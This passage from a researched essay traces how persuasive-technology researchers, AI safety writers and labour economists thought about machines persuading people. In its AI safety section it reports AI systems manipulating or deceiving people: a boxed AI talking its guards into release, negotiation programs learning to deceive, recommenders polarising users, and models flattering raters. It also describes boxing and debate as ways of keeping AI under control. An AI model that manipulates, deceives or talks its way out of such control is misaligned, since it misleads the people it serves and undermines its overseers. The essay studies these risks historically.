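This was sensible advice for someone building a theory in 1998, but it discouraged the kind of experiment that would have shown whether machines were catching up with human persuaders. His reason for the advice was methodological, not a belief that computers could not persuade.

### Ethical principles from 1999

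The ethics section of Fogg's 1998 paper gave examples of questionable products, including a slot machine with a compelling story, software that monitors employees' web use, and an installation program that secretly sends personal information to the company. For each, he asked who gained and who lost. He wanted researchers to act as watchdogs by identifying persuasive techniques, measuring their intended and unintended effects, publishing the findings and taking action against harmful products if necessary.

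Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999), in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, went further and proposed eight principles:

1. The intended outcome must be one that would be ethical without the technology, or if nobody had been persuaded.
2. The designers' motives must be ones that would be ethical behind ordinary persuasion.
3. Designers must take responsibility for all reasonably predictable outcomes.
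4. Designers must respect users' privacy at least as much as their own.
5. Designers must closely scrutinise any technology that passes personal information to a third party.
6. Designers should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, except where this would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal.
7. The technology must not misinform people in order to persuade them.
8. Designers should never try to persuade people of something that they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves.

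Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander cited the flattery experiment as evidence that computers can use the same methods as human persuaders. They also thought people are less prepared for dishonest machines than for dishonest people. Buyers suspect a car salesman and watch for signs of lying, but they do not expect a device to deceive them and have no instinct for detecting it.

Every year they invited students to submit "dark side" designs, fictional products with troubling implications. One, described in a professional magazine in 1999, was My Secret Pal, a doll that tells children its secrets so that they will confide theirs, which their parents can later search. The doll exploits attachment to a machine, but the main worry is privacy. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander did not ask whether the child might come to need the doll.

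The principles have gaps that matter for AI. The exception to disclosure permits manipulation as long as the goal is good. The principle about outcomes depends on what designers can reasonably predict. This worked when programmers wrote each response by hand, but it is harder to apply to a model trained on people's ratings.

### Affective computing and the exercise adviser

Rosalind Picard worked at MIT on machines that respond to emotion. Her 1997 book *Affective Computing* defined the field as computing that relates to, arises from or deliberately influences emotions. Some of this work aims to recognize emotions from signals such as heart rate or skin conductivity, which sensors record and software searches for patterns that go with different emotional states. In 2001 Picard and colleagues reported 81% accuracy in distinguishing eight states, though they had trained and tested the system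 on one person. Economists later used the difficulty of such work to judge which jobs were safe from automation.

A machine can also influence emotions without recognising them well. In *This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (2002), Klein, Moon and Picard described a text program that asked frustrated users how they felt and responded with sympathy. These users then spent significantly longer with the system that had frustrated them than users whose feelings the computer had ignored or who could only vent. The researchers wanted to help people recover from frustration, but a company could use the same approach to keep people using a bad product.

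Timothy Bickmore, Picard's doctoral student, then studied how people relate to computers over weeks. In *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, Bickmore and Picard (2005) introduced "relational agents", programs designed to build long-term social and emotional relationships with their users. They asked 101 people to use a computer system every day for a month as part of a programme to increase exercise. Some users had an animated adviser called Laura that made small talk, expressed empathy and referred back to earlier conversations. Others had a version of Laura that gave the same advice without these behaviours, and a control group had no adviser.

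After four weeks, users of the relational version liked, respected and trusted Laura more than users of the plainer version did. They also had a significantly stronger desire to keep working with her. In *Towards Caring Machines* (2004), Bickmore and Picard reported that, among the 60 people who had used either version, those who used the relational one felt more cared for but did not exercise significantly more.

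Bickmore and Picard's trial is the best evidence from the period against the claim about effect. It used random assignment and a fair comparison, and it lasted a month, much longer than the sessions on politeness and flattery. It shows that designers could deliberately make people feel cared for by a machine and want to keep using it, even when they could reply only by choosing from a menu. But feeling close to the adviser did not lead people to exercise more, and wanting to continue is not the same as emotional dependence. Bickmore and Picard discussed the ethics of their work, but they measured the relationship mainly as a benefit.

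### Turkle's warnings and the replies

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at MIT who had once taught with Weizenbaum, thought this success was the problem. For years she watched children and older people with robotic toys and pets and interviewed them about it. In *Alone Together* (2011) she argued that sociable robots press people's "Darwinian buttons" by making eye contact, following movement and seeming to need care. People become attached to what they look after, so they can grow fond of a robot that seems to need their attention even if it gives them nothing in return.

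One of Turkle's examples was Miriam, a 72-year-old woman in a nursing home whose son had cut off contact with her. Miriam stroked Paro, a robotic baby seal, and told it that she knew it was sad. Turkle accepted that Miriam felt comforted, but was disturbed that she was confiding in something that could not understand her while the people around her stood back. Turkle feared that people would first accept robots as better than nothing, and later prefer them because robots do not disappoint or make demands.

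Turkle believed that machines cannot feel empathy and should not fill roles that call for it, but she rejected the claim that they cannot move people as an empathetic person would. She opposed companion robots because she expected people to become attached to them.

Her opponents questioned whether feeling matters so much. In *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007), David Levy argued that if a robot behaves as though it loves someone, that can be enough for the person. Others argued, as Colby had for computer therapy, that many lonely people have no human company available. In 2008 Marian Banks and colleagues reported some supporting evidence from a trial with 38 care home residents, some of whom were visited by a living dog and some by AIBO, a robotic dog made by Sony. Both reduced loneliness compared with no visits, and the researchers found no significant difference between them.

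That result supports the view that robots can help, but the trial was small and did not address Turkle's main fear. To test that fear, researchers would have had to follow people for longer and record whether families visited less or residents lost interest in human company. Turkle did not have that evidence either. Her interviews show how people can become attached to machines, but without a comparison group they cannot show how often attachment does harm or whether the same people would have been lonelier without a robot.

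### Danger or design opportunity

Reeves and Nass mostly saw an opportunity to make products more likeable, and their chapters contain rules for designers, such as having an on-screen character say goodbye before it disappears. They also expected their research to help explain harm from media, but they gave that far less space. *Computers as social actors*, a passage from a work on software agents, records that people cited the Stanford studies to answer the criticism that giving programs social intelligence was frivolous. They argued that if users respond socially anyway, designers may as well plan for it.

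In *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* (2010), Nass and Yen describe how Nass tried to make people like Clippy, the unpopular animated paperclip in Microsoft Office. He looked through research on how unpopular people make friends and decided that the most powerful way was to create a scapegoat. In his version, when a user said that Clippy's help had been useless, Clippy said it was angry and suggested complaining to Microsoft. Nass deliberately used fake emotion to win users over and presented this as a clever fix.

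Fogg, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander recognized both the benefits and the risks of persuasive technology from the start. Fogg's Stanford Persuasive Tech Lab says it began teaching the ethics of persuasive technology soon after it opened in 1997. Picard also discussed emotional manipulation and privacy in her 1997 book. These researchers took manipulation seriously as an ethical problem, but they put much less effort into measuring it than into showing that their techniques worked. Apart from Turkle, researchers paid even less attention to emotional dependence.

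A likely explanation for this imbalance is that the researchers' funding, training and professional rewards centered on making computers easier and more pleasant to use. The belief that machines cannot affect people does not explain it, because these researchers had rejected that belief and some had disproved it themselves.

Their work reached people outside the field. Tourangeau (2001) cited Nass's experiments at a conference on US federal statistics, because a computer that seems human might lead people to give survey answers that make them look good. In 2019 Tristan Harris, who had studied with Fogg, testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on persuasive technology. By then the subject was how internet platforms hold people's attention, and conversation with machines was a side issue.

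AI safety researchers seem to have made little use of this work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda from 2016, does not cite Reeves, Nass, Fogg, Picard or Turkle. One agenda can't represent a whole field, and its authors may have left out the Stanford experiments because they saw them as research on interfaces, not because they thought machines incapable of persuasion. Reeves and Nass had stressed that a computer needs no artificial intelligence to get a social response, so people concerned with highly intelligent machines had little reason to consult their work.

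## 2001 to 2021: How AI safety researchers thought about persuasion

AI safety researchers try to anticipate and prevent harm from AI systems, and many of them concentrate on systems that may one day be more capable than people. Several early writers in the field assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine could talk people into almost anything. The opposite belief, that machines could not persuade anyone, could have kept manipulation off the field's agenda.

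### Persuasion as a power of superintelligence

One early proposal for controlling an advanced AI was to seal it in hardware that could affect the world only through a text conversation with its makers. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the dangers of AI, twice played such an AI in an online conversation and both times talked the other person into releasing it. *AI in a box*, a forum post (Arepo, 2011), reports that both people had doubted beforehand that they would release it. Some people who thought about AI risk therefore held the claim about effect, and Yudkowsky was arguing against them. He called his results anecdotal, and because a person did the persuading, they are not evidence of what a machine could do.

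Yudkowsky was writing about a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than people. His account opens with an imaginary dialogue in which the speaker who warns that "humans are not secure" concedes that confinement might work for an AI less intelligent than humans.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar assumption in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which did much to bring AI risk to wider attention. He listed six "superpowers" that could help a machine take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. A machine with the social manipulation superpower could recruit human supporters, talk its guards into giving it internet access, and sway governments and organisations.

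Bostrom used "superpower" to mean an ability far above the human level, and he thought that building a machine with even one would probably be as hard as building human-level AI in general. Social manipulation would therefore arrive late, at about the same time as the other five. Anyone who accepted this had a reason to work on controlling superintelligent machines, but little reason to test the chatbots of 2014. Bostrom was asking what would let a machine take over the world, and winning over one user in twenty would not be enough for that. He did not deny that weaker systems could influence people.

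### Influence on people in the technical agendas

In the following years, machine learning researchers began to write agendas of safety problems that they could study in existing systems. The best known, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), came from six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It covered only accidents, meaning harm that designers do not intend. Its main example was an office cleaning robot that might knock over a vase or close its eyes to avoid seeing any mess.

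Amodei and colleagues explained why they worried more about machines that act than machines that talk. Systems that only give people recommendations, "such as speech systems", typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", whereas a machine that runs an industrial process can do damage that people may be unable to correct. This is as close as the agenda comes to the claim about effect. Their reasoning seems to be that a person stands between a recommendation and any action, and can refuse to act. That protects people only if the recommendation does not mislead or pressure them, a condition Amodei and colleagues did not discuss at that point.

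Other parts of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" do discuss influence on people. Amodei and colleagues worried that an agent whose reward depends on a human would have an incentive "to coerce or harm them" to get it, and they wanted ways to make an agent pursue reward without trying to manipulate human behaviour. They also pointed out that a robot trained on whether the user seems happy with the office might hide a mess under the rug. A chatbot that flatters the people who rate it exploits the same kind of loophole, but they didn't extend the example to chatbots.

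Another example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is an advertising algorithm that shows popular ads in larger type, which makes them more popular still. The paper treats this as a flaw in using clicks to measure which ads are useful. It says companies could detect or replace such systems with only "a temporary loss of revenue", and it does not consider how the ads affected the people who saw them.

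"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) gives deliberate misuse one line in a list of related topics, citing an open letter about autonomous weapons. It does not discuss fraud carried out through conversation or users who become attached to a machine.

Five years later, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind looked back at this work in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021). They found that most reviews of the field had assumed a "delegate agent", a system that acts on a person's behalf, often in the physical world. In one 2017 set of tests, agents moved around a grid. A 2018 overview took its examples from video games and similar grids, and a 2018 literature review did not focus on language either. Everitt was the lead author of that literature review, so he was partly describing a gap in his own earlier work.

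They also found exceptions. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and colleagues had concluded that an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions would still be dangerous, but they assumed that it was at least as intelligent as a human. In 2018 Peter Henderson and colleagues had examined how dialogue systems could offend or harm their users.

Kenton and colleagues suggested that language systems had received little attention because researchers thought they had "limited abilities to cause serious harm". They cited *Concrete Problems* for this view and disagreed with it. This is the most direct statement by people in the field that a belief about what machines could do had held back research. But they qualified their explanation with "perhaps", and the belief they described was about harm in general. Someone could think a chatbot is persuasive and still consider it much less dangerous than a malfunctioning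 power grid.

### Why debate needs good judges

One group of safety researchers made human gullibility a central concern. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, wanted a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check directly. They proposed training a system to argue against a copy of itself:

1. Both debaters see a question, and each gives an answer.
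2. They take turns making short statements in which they defend their own answer or attack the other one.
3. A human judge reads the debate and chooses the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training adjusts the system towards whatever wins.

In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument until it reaches a point he or she can settle, without needing to know everything about the two places.

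Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Let H be a judge who can make only quick checks, and q a question with a yes or no answer. If one system tries to convince the judge, the answer is yes when there is some argument x that the judge accepts:

∃x H(q, x)

If a second system can reply, the answer is yes only when there is an argument x that the judge still accepts after every possible reply y:

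∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough turns and perfect play, a quick judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes questions that would take far too long to check directly. But this theorem is about a judge who applies H without error, and people make mistakes.

The method therefore depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Training rewards winning, whether or not the winner was honest. Two equally skilled honest debaters would each win half the time, so if a liar could beat an honest opponent more often than that because judges fell for the lie, training would push the system towards lying. If the liar won less than half the time, training would push it towards honesty. The method can still work if judges believe a lie at first, as long as they usually change their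 minds once the opponent exposes it.

The experimental evidence for this was thin. In the one formal experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. But the debaters could not lie about the pixels, and flattery and fear have no effect on an image classifier. The researchers also played an informal game in which people argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and found it extremely difficult to lie successfully. The judges in that game had no stake in the answer and probably no prior opinion about it.

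Irving and colleagues discussed these weaknesses, and one of their headings reads "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They noted that people tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, and that a judge might cling to an emotionally convincing point even after its source was caught misleading them. Citing Yudkowsky's 2002 account, they also warned that a strong AI might talk a human into doing something dangerous. They thought a single short sentence was unlikely to do this, so they suggested keeping statements short and letting the other debater expose the attempt.

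These researchers did not hold the claim about effect. But they wanted to protect the judges who supervise an AI system during training, and did not discuss people who might later use it for company or advice. They also expected debates in ordinary language to come later, because conversational programs were still far below human performance. Whether judges are good enough remained unsettled long afterwards. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) still listed the claim that a system that wins debates is mostly honest among those that such a safety case needs.

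### Recommender systems that change their users

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, posts or ads people see, gave safety researchers an example of machines that could influence people without being superintelligent or able to hold a conversation. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a program rewarded for clicks can get more of them either by learning what users like or by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict.

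Suppose a user clicks on 50% of moderate political videos and 30% of partisan ones, but would click on 80% of partisan videos after watching enough of them. A program that maximises the chance of the next click will recommend moderate videos. A program that maximises clicks over a year may recommend partisan ones, even if it doesn't understand politics or intend to persuade anyone, because the clicks gained later can outnumber those lost at first.

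Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh tested this idea in a 2021 simulation. Their program learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations so that its later ones would succeed more often. The simulation shows that the incentive can produce this behaviour, but the simulated users changed their views according to rules that the researchers had chosen. Evidence from real platforms was mixed. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) cited counterexamples as well as research in which recommender systems responded to some users with increasingly extreme material.

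This work on recommender systems covered unintended persuasion, which Fogg had excluded in the 1990s by counting a computer as persuasive only if somebody meant it to be. It also gave safety researchers a reason to worry that AI could influence people before it became superintelligent. It was weaker evidence about persuasion through conversation, because a recommender system only selects content that other people have made.

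### Persuasion before superintelligence

In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent short articles. That November, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* that powerful persuasion tools might arrive before AI with general human-level ability. Bostrom had thought that a machine with any of the superpowers he described would probably need that level of general ability. Kokotajlo wrote that persuasion does not require it, because most of the tools already existed in weak forms and could gradually improve.

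His examples included chatbots with millions of daily users. A company might first train such a chatbot to keep people talking, then retrain it to promote an ideology or a government. He also imagined a "coach" that would read a person's past conversations and advise someone else on how to persuade them. A program that couldn't converse well might still be good at this. Unlike any human persuader, the coach could also learn from millions of conversations with similar people.

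Kokotajlo labelled the essay speculation and expected persuasion tools to improve slowly, with defences improving too. He worried mainly that even a modest decline in people's ability to reason together would make every other problem, including AI safety, harder to solve. He gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools were a more important problem than AI alignment, the task of making AI systems do what people intend. He also suspected that the subject might not be very neglected, since many people were already warning about filter bubbles and recommendation algorithms.

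The safety researcher Beth Barnes made a more detailed forecast in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She defined three kinds of persuasive system and estimated the probability that each would be possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. She assumed about $100 million of effort on top of general progress in AI.

| System | What would count | Probability |
|---|---|---|
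| Highly competent persuader | A person who knows that the AI may be lying has a 50% chance of trusting it over other sources after talking to it | 15% |
| Companion | After some months, a user has a 50% chance of an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions as a charismatic partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | A user has a 50% chance of preferring its advice to that of friends on questions they cannot check, and lets it filter their news | 30% |

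Barnes called these numbers "very made-up". The 30% is her estimate of the chance that chatbots people bond with would come early enough to matter separately from the dangers of more capable AI, not the chance that people would ever bond with chatbots.

She thought persuasion suited existing training methods because success is cheap to measure. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations, and after each one the person could report what they now believed. Training a system to explain things correctly is harder, because an expert has to check the explanation. She also warned that training on simple customer feedback would produce systems that tell people what they want to hear, even if nobody set out to build a persuasive system.

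Barnes cited ELIZA and Replika, a companion chatbot, as evidence that even very weak systems can give people the illusion of talking to a person. She also took seriously several reasons for doubt: humans probably evolved some resistance to manipulation, political canvassing in the United States seemed to have small effects, and only about 5% of Americans had switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. But she argued that most persuaders get very little of anyone's time, whereas a companion chatbot might get hours a day.

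She still judged the threat perhaps ten times smaller than that from the standard scenarios in which AI systems pursue goals of their own. Kokotajlo replied that she had concentrated on exotic cases. He thought that cheaper censorship and somewhat more effective propaganda could be very dangerous even without charming chatbots.

Meanwhile, DeepMind researchers were bringing influence into more formal work on safety. Kenton and colleagues proposed that a language system manipulates someone when it benefits from the person's response and got that response in one of three ways. It bypassed their rational deliberation, gave them a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or pressured them by attaching a penalty to refusal. The benefit can be just a higher score on whatever the system was trained to maximise.

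By this definition, a chatbot that flatters a rater into giving it a better score may be manipulating them even if it has no intentions. The definition is very broad. Kenton and colleagues admitted that it could cover jokes, plot twists and frightening pictures that discourage smoking, but said they would rather notice such cases than miss them. They warned that a system trained on human approval might learn to manipulate the people giving that approval. They reported that attempts to measure or reduce manipulation were at an early stage and that nobody had studied the problem specifically for language systems.

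Later in 2021, Weidinger and colleagues listed 21 risks from language models, including personalised scams, in which a model could keep up a conversation with the victim, and conversational systems that exploit users' trust. They cited later work in the tradition of Nass and Moon, so by then the laboratory research on social responses to computers had reached at least some people working on AI safety.

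"Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models" (2021) excluded risks that depend on superintelligence or on abilities expected to be several years away. It included manipulation, and so treated it as a problem for current systems or their near successors, which Bostrom's list had not done. It marked these risks as "anticipated", meaning that researchers still had to establish how likely they were. Emotional dependence was not among its 21 risks. The closest entries were about relying too much on a humanlike system and about revealing private information, which a company might use to build "addictive applications".

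### Whether the field denied the risk or postponed it

The early record suggests that safety researchers believed machines could persuade people but expected this to become dangerous much later. Yudkowsky and Bostrom thought a superintelligent machine could manipulate almost anyone, and "AI Safety via Debate" built its method around the danger of misleading a judge. If persuasion becomes dangerous only when a machine can also hack, plan and invent, it makes sense to work on controlling that machine first and address persuasion later. Waiting also looked reasonable while conversational programs were poor. Even Barnes, who wrote at length about persuasion, warned that most potential threats are distractions from the biggest ones.

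The main objection to postponing the risk of persuasion until superintelligence arrives is that this assumes weaker machines will not influence people enough to do serious harm. That is the claim about effect, restricted to near-future machines, and *Concrete Problems* came close to asserting it. There was already evidence against it in 2016. Users had confided in ELIZA in the 1960s, and Bickmore and Picard had shown in 2005 that people could feel cared for by a simple automated exercise adviser. In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues reported that programs trained to negotiate had learned to deceive without being designed to. When Barnes argued in 2021 that people bond easily with weak systems, one of her two examples dated from 1966.

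This objection is partly right. Some researchers did underestimate what unintelligent systems could do to people, and Kenton and colleagues, who were in a good position to know, thought this might have reduced the attention the subject received. But the older evidence was about trust and attachment, and included little about serious harm. A careful reader of that research in 2016 could have concluded that chatbots deserved a few experiments, but probably not priority over everything else in the agenda.

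Kokotajlo, Barnes and both DeepMind groups all discussed GPT-3, so the new work followed a large improvement in machine writing. That improvement made experiments more worthwhile and made it harder to believe that talking machines are harmless. Either change could have prompted the new work, and the timing does not show which one did.

Doubt that machines could persuade people does not seem to have been the main obstacle to experiments on the subject, because researchers who never had that doubt did not start earlier. Yudkowsky had argued since 2002 that a machine could talk its way past human guards, and Bostrom had put social manipulation on his list in 2014. Neither went on to test whether existing programs could change the minds of ordinary users, since they were concerned with much more powerful machines.

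## 2003 to 2023: Why economists counted social skills as safe from automation

While AI safety researchers mostly asked what a very powerful machine could do to people, labour economists asked which jobs ordinary computers could take over. Several of their best-known forecasts put persuasion and care among the last kinds of work to be automated, and governments, educators and journalists turned those forecasts into career advice. The economists' view resembles the claim about effect, but they usually meant only that a machine could not do the whole job of someone who persuades or cares for others.

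### Tasks that nobody could write rules for

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) wanted to explain why businesses that adopted computers also employed more college graduates. They treated each job as a bundle of tasks and asked which ones a computer could do. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, as with bookkeeping calculations. They quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi's line "We can know more than we can tell" to describe nonroutine tasks such as driving through city traffic, which most adults could do but nobody could write down as rules.

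They listed "persuading/selling" as a nonroutine task, alongside medical diagnosis, legal writing and managing others. They expected computers to make people who did such work more valuable, as their model of production shows:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Q is output, L_R is routine labour, L_N is nonroutine labour and C is computing power. β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much nonroutine work contributes. The model adds C to L_R to get the total routine input, so computers can replace routine workers, and routine wages fall as computers get cheaper. It multiplies this input by nonroutine labour, so an extra hour of nonroutine work produces more when there is more routine input. If β is one half, quadrupling the routine input doubles what that extra hour adds. For instance, a saleswoman with a good customer database wastes less time on people who will never buy.

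American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the model. Autor and colleagues ranked jobs by how much of each kind of task they involved in 1960. By 1998, the average worker had risen from the 50th percentile to the 62nd for nonroutine work with other people, and fallen from the 50th to the 44th for routine mental work. The shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest.

This is good evidence about the software of those decades, which could not hold much of a conversation, but it cannot show what a better program would do. Autor and colleagues wrote that very few computer technologies could "form persuasive arguments", which was true in 2003, and they said the limit applied "at present". They also warned in a footnote against assuming that a computer must reproduce everything a person does to take over a task. Cash machines replaced much of a bank teller's work without making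 polite conversation. The same reasoning applies to sympathy, but they did not take it that far.

### How Frey and Osborne rated 702 occupations

By 2013 Google had self-driving cars and programs could read handwriting. Autor and colleagues had classed both tasks as nonroutine. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) argued that programs no longer needed written rules because machine learning could find patterns in large amounts of data. They thought that, with enough data, computers could in principle take over almost any task except those limited by three "engineering bottlenecks": perceiving and handling objects in cluttered places, creativity, and social intelligence. They predicted that computers would soon do legal writing and drive trucks, but would not take over persuasion.

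Carl Benedikt Frey studies technology and work, and Michael Osborne is a machine learning researcher. They turned their argument into numbers as follows:

1. **Describing the jobs.** They took nine ratings for each of 702 occupations from O*NET, a US Labor Department database based largely on surveys of workers. Three ratings covered dexterity and cramped workplaces, and two covered originality and fine arts. The other four were social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.
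2. **Labelling some by hand.** With a group of machine learning researchers, they chose the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.
3. **Training a classifier.** A classifier is a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples. Theirs looked for patterns linking the nine ratings to the 70 labels. It gave each occupation a score, f, and converted it into a probability: P = 1 / (1 + e^−f). Occupations with similar ratings got similar scores.
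4. **Checking it.** They trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, and repeated this 100 times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked the pair correctly about 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.
5. **Rating everything.** They used all 70 labels to estimate a probability for each of the 702 occupations.

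Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7 as "at risk", meaning they could be automated, perhaps within a decade or two. These occupations employed 47% of American workers. The average persuasion rating was 48 for low-risk occupations and 32 for high-risk ones.

That gap reflects labels that people chose, so it does not establish that computers struggle to persuade. Frey, Osborne and their colleagues had given clergy, registered nurses and marriage therapists a 0, and the classifier learned from such labels to give low probabilities to jobs with similar ratings. The researchers had also picked the nine ratings because they already considered these abilities to be bottlenecks. The 89% shows that their judgements followed a consistent pattern, which is how Frey and Osborne presented it, but not that the judgements were right.

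### The evidence from chatbot contests

Frey and Osborne gave separate evidence that social intelligence was a bottleneck. Despite work in affective computing, computers were still poor at recognising natural emotions in real time and worse at responding to them sensibly. Even conversation in plain text was too hard, and programs had so far failed to convince the judges of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the Turing test, that they were human. Frey and Osborne attributed this to the large amount of common sense that people have but find hard to put into words.

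The Loebner Prize was fair evidence that the chatbots of 2013 conversed badly, but much weaker evidence about whether they could comfort or persuade anyone. The judges were looking for signs of a machine, whereas the secretary who wanted privacy with ELIZA and the people who felt cared for by an automated exercise adviser knew they were using a program. A chatbot could lose every round of the contest and still influence people who didn't mind that it was a machine. Frey and Osborne cited research on affective computing and social robots as work in progress, but did not discuss experiments in which simple programs had won people's trust.

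Frey and Osborne also set a demanding standard for automation. They gave an occupation a 1 only if computers could do all of it, and said they were not measuring cases in which a machine does some tasks and frees the worker for others. A publicist might therefore keep her job while software writes most of her persuasive copy, which would leave her readers exposed to machine persuasion.

### A publicist and a telemarketer

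Public relations specialists and telemarketers both persuade people for a living, yet Frey and Osborne's classifier put them far apart.

| Occupation | Estimated probability of automation | Label given by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Recreational therapists | 0.0028 (lowest of 702) | None |
| Marriage and family therapists | 0.014 | 0 |
| Public relations and fundraising managers | 0.015 | None |
| Public relations specialists | 0.18 | None |
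| Insurance sales agents | 0.92 | None |
| Telemarketers | 0.99 (highest of 702) | None |

In the formula, a probability of 0.18 corresponds to a score of about −1.5, and 0.99 to about 4.6. Nobody had labelled either occupation by hand, so the difference came from their ratings and how closely these resembled those of the 70 labelled jobs.

Frey and Osborne admitted that high probabilities of automation for sales jobs seemed counterintuitive. They explained that cashiers, rental clerks and telemarketers deal with people all day but do not necessarily need much social intelligence. The distinction is sensible, because a telemarketer can follow a script with strangers, while a publicist has to work out what reporters and clients want and stay on good terms with them for years.

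But the distinction is much less reassuring about risk than about publicists' jobs. A fraudster who calls thousands of people with the same story works more like a telemarketer than a publicist. Frey and Osborne's ranking therefore implied that one of the kinds of persuasion most useful to criminals would be among the first to be automated. They were studying employment and did not draw this conclusion, and readers who remembered only that persuasion was a bottleneck to automation would have missed it.

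The low figure for fundraising managers is compatible with the later finding that an AI system raised more money in conversation than professional fundraisers did. Frey and Osborne were estimating whether a computer could do the entire job, which also includes planning campaigns and supervising staff.

### What Deming found about social skills and pay

In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), the economist David Deming studied how the job market had already changed, whereas Frey and Osborne had speculated about its future. He rated each occupation's need for social skills by averaging four O*NET measures: coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness. Between 1980 and 2012, jobs that needed a lot of these skills grew by 11.8 percentage points as a share of all American jobs, while jobs that needed a lot of mathematics but little social interaction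 shrank by 3.3 points.

Deming explained this with a model in which workers trade tasks much as countries trade goods. Suppose one engineer is quick at calculations and another at writing reports. They get more done if each does the task they are quicker at, but they lose some of the gain to explaining the work, arranging the trade and misunderstanding each other. Social skill reduces that loss. It is most valuable in jobs with varied and unpredictable tasks, where workers gain more from trading.

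Deming then looked at a national survey that had followed young Americans since 1979. It contained no proper test of social skill, so he combined four answers into one score: how outgoing people said they were, how outgoing they remembered being at age six, how many clubs they joined in high school and whether they played sports. People who scored one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average person and someone in the top sixth, earned 10.7% more per hour. The difference fell to 5.5% after he adjusted for cognitive test scores. Social skills also predicted wages better for people who started work in the mid-2000s than for those who started in the mid-1980s.

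Kim and Kwon (2024), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes*, later found that this growth in the reward for social skills was mostly limited to workers with a college education. The evidence on wages therefore did not support the advice that everyone should rely on their social skills.

Deming studied people who work with other people and did not test any machine. He offered automation as one possible reason for the trend, writing that social interaction had "at least so far" proved difficult to automate. He attributed the difficulty to tacit knowledge, as Autor and colleagues had, and to the human ability to work out what others are thinking. His wage figures would be just as accurate if computers could already persuade people very well but few employers used them for it.

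### How a forecast became career advice

Frey and Osborne concluded their 2013 paper by writing that, to win the race against technology, workers "will have to acquire creative and social skills". Deming's work seemed to confirm this. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which had circulated an early version of his paper, reported in its digest in 2015 that high-paying, difficult-to-automate jobs increasingly require social skills. *Strong social skills increasingly valuable*, a 2017 news article, reported his "good news" that people could still thrive where computers "come up woefully short: interacting with other people", but it omitted the earlier qualifier "at least so far".

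International bodies and governments gave similar advice. In its 2016 report on the future of jobs, the World Economic Forum predicted that employers across industries would want social skills such as persuasion and emotional intelligence more than narrow technical skills. That December, the White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, which drew on Frey and Osborne's estimates and said AI still could not replicate social intelligence. In 2017 the education company Pearson and the British innovation foundation Nesta published a forecast, co-written by Osborne, of the skills people would need in 2030. It stressed interpersonal skills and recommended that schools and employers prepare for the demand for them.

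Much of this was reasonable advice for students. A school-leaver choosing a career in 2016 needed to know which skills employers would pay for over the next decade or so, and a good nurse or manager did need to get on with people. But people mistakenly shortened "employers will still pay humans for this" to "machines can't do this". The first statement can stay true long after the second becomes false, because patients may prefer a human nurse, the law may require one, or a machine may be unable to lift a patient out of bed.

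The advice continued after the conditions that had produced it changed. In December 2025, the World Economic Forum said that machines cannot empathise. This was three years after the release of ChatGPT and two years after Frey and Osborne had changed their minds about much of the work requiring social skills that people do through a screen.

### The revisions of 2023

The consulting firm McKinsey had estimated in 2017 when technology would match human performance in various abilities that people use at work. It revised those estimates in *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023). A chart in McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI* shows how far the middle estimates moved:

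| Ability | 2017 estimate | 2023 estimate | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing social and emotional cues | 2037 | 2030 | 7 |
| Reasoning about social and emotional situations | 2050 | 2033 | 17 |
| Producing social and emotional responses | 2048 | 2031 | 17 |
| Understanding natural language | 2055 | 2025 | 30 |
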